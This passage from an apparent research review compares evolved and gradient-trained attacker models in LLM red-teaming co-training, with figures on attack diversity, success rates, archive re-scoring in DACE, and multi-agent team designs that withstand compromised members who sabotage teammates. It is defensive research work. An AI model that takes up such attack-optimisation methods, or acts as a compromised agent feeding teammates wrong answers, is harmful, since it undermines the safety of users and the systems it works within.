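No study has trained the same language-model team against both evolved and gradient-trained attackers, so the choice between the two depends on indirect evidence, mostly from studies of a single defending model.

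Gradient training makes attackers stronger but tends to make their attacks less varied, a problem that *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also reported. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters and rewarded it only for success. After 24 updates in each of three runs, its attacks for the same goal were only 61% to 63% as varied as the untrained attacker's, while the median success rate in training rose from 4% to 40%. In two runs variety increased at first, so an early check would have missed the problem.

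Researchers disagree about whether a learning defender prevents this narrowing. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker trained alone settled on a few patterns, while one trained with a defender kept producing varied attacks. But *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that 83% to 88% of late attacks shared an opening when the defender was learning, and 80% to 92% when it was frozen. In that experiment, the defender learned little between attacker updates, so the old attacks may have kept working.

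In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) update an attacker, a single defender and an evaluator in turn. For their 14-billion-parameter defender, ten rounds lowered the attack success rate from 13.9% to 4.4% on one benchmark and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another, with almost no change in reasoning scores. They also varied how the attacker trained, and the next table shows the results. A higher diversity score means more varied attacks, and the last two columns show the attacker's success rate against two other models.

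| Attacker's training | Diversity score | Success against a weak model (%) | Success against a stronger model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning opponents and a penalty for repetition | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Learning opponents only | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

The attacker with neither safeguard produced almost the same text every time. It nearly always beat the weak model and almost never beat the stronger one, so a high success rate against one target is weak evidence of an attacker's general strength. Tan and colleagues also warn that one of the three models could improve too quickly and destabilise training, and they offer no way to control this.

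Rewarding the attacker for variety and keeping an archive of its attacks can counter this narrowing. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, and gives the attacker extra reward for filling cells with few attacks in the archive. Late in training, the *DACE* attacker covered 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for the attacker from *MAGIC* (2026), an earlier method that also trains the two sides in turn. The *MAGIC* attacker's average success rate against four unfamiliar models fell to 14% by step 300, below the untrained attacker's 33%. The *DACE* attacker reached 68%.

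The archive in *DACE* also avoids a weakness of ROMANCE's, which deletes its oldest attacker however dangerous it still is. *DACE* estimates the threat of each stored attack as

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + s}{2 + s + f},$$

where $s$ counts the times it worked and $f$ the times it failed. Both counts shrink by 10% in every round, so old results gradually matter less. An attack that has just worked once starts at 0.67. If it fails in the next round, the counts are 0.9 and 1, and the estimate drops to 0.49. After another failure it drops to 0.38, below the 0.45 limit, and the algorithm deletes the attack. The algorithm chooses attacks to replay by drawing a random value from each one's range of plausible threat levels, so it sometimes retests attacks it knows little about.

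Evolutionary search is practical because, as Dong and colleagues note, it needs only a score for each candidate text. Reinforcement learning shares part of this advantage. It needs gradients of the attacker's own model but not of its target, so it can also train against a model whose weights are secret. Evolution also doesn't guarantee variety. If the pool keeps whatever works best, it can fill up with variants of one successful text, and *Evo-MARL* has no rule to prevent this.

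*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) also searches for both team designs and attacks, but uses language models instead of gradients. One model designs a team, choosing its members, their tools and who may talk to whom. Another model rewrites one member's instructions to cause as much harm as possible. The attacker makes 25 attempts, learning from its five strongest attacks so far, and the designer then revises the team. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety under the strongest attacks rose from 1.7 to 3.8 for a travel-planning team and from 3.2 to 4.6 for a coding team.

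In many of the resulting teams, one agent must order an action, another must draft it and a third must approve it before it happens. Most teams stayed safe with up to three compromised members. In one case, designing for three compromised members from the start lowered a personal-assistant team's quality score from 3.4 to 1.5.

The evidence favours gradient-trained attackers combined with a reward for variety and an archive that re-scores old attacks. Evolution or model-driven search makes sense when training an attacker is too expensive, or when the designer can change the team's structure but not the models. A fair test would start both kinds of attacker from the same texts, give them the same number of attempts against the team, and then train new attackers against each finished team.

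### Missing controls

Neither *Evo-MARL* nor *AdvEvo-MARL* includes that last step. Both tested the finished teams with existing attack methods and fixed sets of prompts, so their low attack success rates are weak evidence of how the teams would fare against an intruder who can practise against them. Results for single models suggest that such an intruder could succeed much more often. *DARWIN* (2026) found that defenders from earlier co-training work were still vulnerable to its newly evolved attacker. The *DACE* defender did well against single-message attacks, but attacks spread over several messages still achieved 79% of harmful goals, down from 95% before training.

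Several other checks are also missing:

- **Spread between training runs.** Neither team study reports it. Wang and colleagues give means and standard deviations over three runs for their single agent.
- **Attackers and defenders from different stages.** *DACE* and *DARWIN* both test old and new versions against each other, which can reveal forgetting or cycles. The two team studies do not.
- **Harmless requests that look harmful.** A team can keep its maths scores and still refuse such requests. Yu and colleagues tested for this, and their 7-billion defender answered 94% of the safe requests in one benchmark, the same as before training.
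- **A varied attack budget.** Neither team study measures how protection changes with the number of corrupted messages or agents, as Yuan and colleagues did for StarCraft.
- **Sabotage without harmful content.** A compromised agent could simply feed its teammates wrong answers, which is the closest equivalent of a hijacked StarCraft unit. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) comes nearer to this case. It trains pairs of agents to debate maths problems, and its agents kept reasoning correctly with unreliable partners more often than agents with ordinary training.
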